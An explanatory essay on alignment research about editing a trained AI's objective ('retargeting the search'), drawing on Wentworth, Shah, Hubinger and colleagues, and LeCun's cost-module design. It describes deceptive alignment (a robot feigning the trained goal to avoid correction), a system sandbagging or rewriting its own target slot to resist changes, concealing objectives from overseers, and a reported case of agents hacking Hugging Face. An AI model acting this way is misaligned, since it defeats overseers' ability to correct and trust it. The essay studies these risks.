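Wentworth admits several other difficulties. The editor would probably have to compose the target in the system's internal terms instead of picking it from a list, and Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". Editing would also have to start during training, while the search is only partly formed, so that a system with the wrong goal never becomes capable. But *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of this research programme, still has retargeting the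 search as its final step, after a better theory of agency and abstraction has made interpretability reliable.

*What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) gives two reasons to expect a general search. The first is that a system facing many kinds of problem can store one procedure for all of them, which is more compact than storing one for each. Training tends to find compact solutions because they leave more parameters free to take any value, so more settings of the weights implement them. The second is that search works by breaking problems into parts. Planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle is easier after planning one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a procedure that accepts any destination can do both. Such a search needs somewhere to put each new target as it works.

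The compactness argument builds on Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, who also offer a toy model of how varied tasks favour search. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend on N environments, each of which needs its own behaviour. Spending f(x) bits gives the network a search process that contributes x bits in whatever environment it meets. Training divides the remaining bits among the N environments. It then favours the x that maximises

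(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With two environments, the best x is 1, so nearly the whole budget goes into ready-made responses. With 100 environments, the best x is 50, and with 200 or more it is 100, so the whole budget goes into search. This choice of f is arbitrary, and Hubinger and colleagues call their simplifying assumptions questionable, but the model shows why a system trained on one narrow task might never need a general search.

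### Search or habits

Other pressures work against search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to favour responses worked out in advance. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar objection in the comments on Wentworth's proposal. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of the selection has to happen while it generates those plans. If the part that generates plans has adapted to the old goal, someone who changes only the goal used in the final comparison will get whichever of the old plans best suits the new goal.

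Wentworth replied that efficient search does more than list plans and compare them. It can generate its own guidance by ignoring some constraints. In a maze without walls, the best route to the exit is a straight line, and the search can use the length of that line to choose which openings to try first in the real maze. This works for any start and any exit, so the guidance depends much more on the environment than on the goal.

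Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised rules for judging positions. Its search could in principle pursue a different goal, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But its rules estimate which side is likely to win, so they would not suit the new goal, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Until the program learned new rules, it would pursue pawns much less efficiently than it pursues a win. The commenter worried that retargeted systems would likewise be less efficient than unedited ones and lose out to them.

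Others in the discussion replied that a system general enough to be dangerous must already handle many tasks. They also thought an edited system could be less efficient and still good enough, as long as people edited all the powerful systems. Wentworth added that if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, a system without one may not be very dangerous.

The Craftax agent seemed to rely on reflexes, which is some evidence for habits. But it learned only one game, and the toy model would predict less general search there than in a system with more varied training. *Searching for Goals* suggests that agents built on language models could be easier to retarget, because training on so much text may have taught them goals close to any an editor would want. Researchers also lack an agreed test for the first premise. *Searching for Search* argues that researchers don't know what "search"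 covers beyond the familiar algorithms.

### One target or many influences

Shah asked whether someone who fully understood a human brain and could edit it would be able to retarget its search. Shah expected not, but Wentworth expected they would, because people take on very different tasks when others ask them to. Wentworth gave the example of a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. Such a person must have a search process that accepts new targets. But Wentworth also thinks that most people act mainly from habit, and that someone whose search had one fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly, unlike a normal human.

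The colleague's tasks are targets, though, rather than an objective. Another part of the mind decides which tasks to accept and when to drop them, and Shah asked whether the editor was supposed to remove that part. Wentworth answered that a search calls itself on smaller problems, and that the editor should change only the outermost call. A robot delivering a parcel, for example, may search for a way through a locked door, and then for a key to open it. Overwriting "find the key" would divert the robot for a while before it returned to the parcel, whereas overwriting "deliver the parcel" would change all the searches below it.

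Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure but still expected search to play a smaller part. A human brain may have no outermost call. Hunger, affection, fear and habit can each start a search and interrupt another, so someone trying to edit the brain could understand all its mechanisms and still find no single target to change.

A system with an outermost target could also store other copies of it, as the language model in the grid world seemed to do. An edit could suppress the old goal without erasing it, as edits to stored facts often do.

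### Decoding the target

If researchers find a vector that the search process reads as its target, they still have to work out what the vector means. In a register machine, a cell that contains 47 could hold a distance, a price or the address of another cell, and the only way to tell which is to look at the instructions that use it.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns rewards when a lamp is on. In training, pressing a button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that aims to press the button would behave the same in training as one that aims to light the lamp, and a target vector that becomes active near the button would be consistent with either goal. Disconnecting the lamp and letting the agent see this would distinguish the two goals. But somebody has to think of that test, and a goal such as "help the user" can be confused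 with far more similar goals than "light the lamp" can.

Writing a new target requires translating it from human concepts into the system's own. Even a correct translation may not last, because a system can reorganise its concepts as it learns more about the world. Wentworth warns that the target may then stop working unless the system handles such changes well.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to research it could test on current ones. Nanda cites Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model detects that it is being evaluated, in which simply adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. This kind of steering can be useful without decoding an objective, but it doesn't provide the translation that retargeting needs.

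A capable system might also conceal its objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that choosing systems by their internal workings may succeed only if the overseer is better at finding problems than the system is at hiding them. Still, a method that could read the objective would help even if nobody could rewrite the objective directly, because developers could change the training, retrain the system and check the result.

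### Objectives written in and objectives pointed to

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained system could come to pursue the goal its training rewards. In *internal alignment*, training adjusts the system's own objective until it matches that goal. In *corrigible alignment*, the system models the goal as it models other facts, and its objective points to that model. Internal alignment is like storing a copy of a number in a memory cell, while corrigible alignment is like storing a pointer to the number.

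Suppose a household robot waters the plants on Mondays, and the owner now prefers Thursdays. If "water the plants on Mondays" is written into the robot's objective, the robot can learn the new preference and still water them on Mondays. Someone has to find that part of the objective and overwrite it. If the objective is "do what the owner wants", the robot only needs to learn the new preference. Updating that one piece of information then changes every plan that depends on it, as edits to a shared memory did in small networks that reread it.

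The pointer brings its own risk, because the robot acts on its model of the owner's wishes and will competently do the wrong thing if that model is wrong or someone tampers with it. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the pointer also points to what training rewards, which may differ from what the developers intended.

A third kind of system also has an accurate model of what people want but uses it only to avoid correction. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. In their example, training rewards a robot for reaching corner A of a grid, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B. The robot makes five runs, and training can change it only after run one and run two. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the last three.

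Edits would affect these systems differently:

| Kind of system | Overwriting the objective | Overwriting the model of what people want |
|---|---|---|
| Written-in objective | The system pursues the new goal | Little changes |
| Pointed-to objective | The system pursues the new goal and stops following people's wishes | The system pursues what it now takes people to want, until it learns better |
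| Deceptive | The system pursues the new goal | The system changes how it behaves while it expects correction |

The right-hand column matters for testing. Suppose an editor makes the deceptive robot believe that training rewards corner C. It will go to C in the first two runs, as a robot with a pointed-to objective would, and the two would behave differently only in the last three. So if a researcher changes a system's model of people's wishes and its behaviour changes to match, this does not show that its objective points to that model.

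Hubinger and colleagues leave open which kind of objective training would produce. A pointed-to objective can be short because the system looks up the details in its surroundings, but this lookup takes computation. The system also needs a model of the goal before its objective can point to that model, and by then it may already have become deceptive. They call this analysis speculative.

### Explicit cost modules

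Engineers can build a place for an objective instead of searching for one in a trained network. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes the best-known design, which comes from Yann LeCun. In this design, a perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts their results. A cost module scores the predicted states, and the system chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost.

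The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and represents basic needs such as avoiding pain and hunger. The *critic* is a trained network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that the intrinsic cost can include damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints on behaviour.

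This design has a search process and a known place for its objective, so it largely meets the first two premises. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a similar planner, keeping its trained world model fixed and changing only the cost function, which compares predicted states with the goal. With the original cost function, the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. With a learned estimate of how reachable a goal was, it reached 98% at both distances.

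The result reversed with another trained copy of the world model, whose one-step prediction error was 0.410 instead of 0.116. With that copy, the learned estimate succeeded 34% of the time and a simple measure based on position 70%. A measure of progress that suits one world model may therefore fail with another, and an editor would have to test it again whenever the model changed. The planner had the same kind of goal in both cases, so the experiment compared ways of measuring progress and did not test a change of objective.

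The third premise is harder to meet by design. Engineers can write a formula for a low battery, but nobody has one for harm to people. A cost module that included harm would need a trained network to recognise it, so the meaning of "harm" would again lie in associative weights, although at a known site. Hubinger and colleagues similarly point out that when a system combines a built-in search with a learned model of the objective, the training data don't determine what that model will do in situations unlike those in training.

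*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes a further separation, with a correctable layer above the optimiser that can evaluate whether the system should pursue an objective at all. The paper leaves the formal specification and experiments to later work, so there is no evidence yet that such a layer would control the system beneath it.

### A changed target and an old reflex

In LeCun's design, a fast policy can also influence behaviour. Planning is slow, so the system trains this policy on planned actions, and the policy can then act without planning or supply the planner's first guess (LeCun, 2022, talk slides). The policy and the critic both depend on the cost used in training, and the critic's predictions would be out of date as soon as someone changed the intrinsic cost.

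Suppose a delivery robot has always taken parcels to the kitchen. At the main junction, left leads to the kitchen and right leads to the workshop. After thousands of deliveries, its fast policy gives "left" a probability of 99%. To save time, the robot calls its planner only when the fast policy's preferred action has a probability below 90%.

An engineer now changes the target from the kitchen to the workshop. The edit passes every internal check, because the target slot contains only "workshop" and the planner would return a route there if the robot called it. But at the main junction the fast policy is 99% certain, so the robot turns left without planning. In an unfamiliar corridor, where the policy gives "left" a probability of only 55%, the robot calls the planner and heads for the workshop. An engineer who tested the edit only in new places would conclude that it had worked.

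To remove the reflex, the engineer has to retrain the policy on routes to the workshop. The odds in favour of "left" are 99 to 1, and they have to fall below 9 to 1 before the planner takes over. The natural log of the odds therefore has to drop from 4.6 to 2.2, which takes 24 corrected examples if each lowers it by 0.1. Ordinary deliveries won't supply these examples, because the robot doesn't plan at that junction. The engineer has to run the planner separately and train the policy on its answers.

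Using the policy only for first guesses might not solve the problem. In a small-scale version of Shah's objection, the policy could suggest ten routes that all start with a wrong left turn. If the planner makes only small changes to them, the robot will pick the best of ten wrong routes.

Giving the policy access to the target slot would help only if the target varied in training. If every delivery goes to the kitchen, the policy can ignore the slot without making mistakes. Small transformers learned to ignore roles for much the same reason when each word always had the same role.

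### Goals written as text

For agents built on language models, the most accessible goal is the one written in their instructions. Anyone can read it, and changing a sentence takes seconds. But the text affects behavior only because the weights dispose the model to follow it. Other habits in the weights can compete with the instructions, as when the grid-world model went after keys it had no use for.

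Developers can give a model a published specification of how it should behave in two ways. They can put it in the prompt, which the model processes on every run, so an edit takes effect at once. They can also use it to train the model, which puts some version of its content into the weights. Rewording the document then changes nothing until they train the model again. If they put a revised version in the prompt of a model trained on the old one, the two may conflict, and developers can't tell from the text alone which one the model will follow.

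Hubinger and colleagues similarly distinguish information about a goal that training builds into a system from information about a goal that arrives through its input. They expect a system to represent the second kind differently and perhaps less stably. A model can understand an instruction perfectly without having it as an objective. Ideally, training would dispose the model to follow whatever instructions it currently has, so that its objective would be a pointer to the text of those instructions.

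In some cases, the instructions may be enough to explain the behaviour. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun, now at AMI Labs, about recent incidents in which AI agents had gone out of control, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

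If that is right, the agents had no hidden goal to find, and the faults lay in the instructions and the sandboxes, which people can already read and change. But an agent that breaks into another company's systems to follow its instructions also has a disposition, learned in training, about which methods are acceptable. Researchers could separate the influence of the instructions from that of training by repeating such a task with an explicit ban on attacking outside systems. If the attacks stopped, editing the instructions would be enough to correct the behaviour; otherwise, the weights would have to change.

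### The costs of an editable goal

A site where overseers can write a goal is also open to attackers. If the goal is in text, an attacker may only need to get a sentence into something the agent reads, such as a web page. If it is in weights or activations, the attacker needs a copy of the model or control of the computer that runs it. Storing the goal in a separate slot would make misuse easier, since a thief could keep all of the system's abilities and change only its goal. A system made of many habits offers limited protection, since changing a tiny share of its weights was enough to redirect the Craftax agent.

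LeCun's design makes the intrinsic cost immutable, so training can't alter it. This protects the objective from drift, but overseers can correct a mistake in it only by replacing the module. Letting authorised people edit the objective would be a compromise, but its security would then depend on how secure the authorisation is.

The system itself could also interfere with correction. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system whose objective extends beyond the next training update has a reason to prevent changes to that objective. In theory, it could deliberately perform badly whenever training altered the objective, so that training would leave the objective unchanged. If it could write to its own target slot, it could undo an edit.

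An addressable goal also makes honest mistakes more harmful. An error in one of an agent's many habits affects some of its behaviour, but an error in the single target of a powerful search affects everything. For that reason, Wentworth doesn't consider retargeting robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a system that doesn't optimise might do acceptable things even with a somewhat wrong objective, because it wouldn't pursue that objective to extremes.

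Finally, a clean slot may not stay clean under further training. Shah asked why training would keep a search general if it only ever serves one goal, when shortcuts for that goal would make it faster. Hubinger and colleagues describe such shortcuts as work that training does in advance. For example, evolution gave humans direct desires for food and company, so they didn't have to work out how each choice would affect the spread of their genes. A retargeted system that trained for long enough on its new goal could acquire shortcuts for that goal too, and the next edit would then be as hard as the first.

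Repeated editing during training, which Wentworth already expects to need, might prevent this if the editors varied the target. After each round of training, they would also have to test the slot by writing in several targets and checking that the system pursues each one, especially in the situations it was trained on most.
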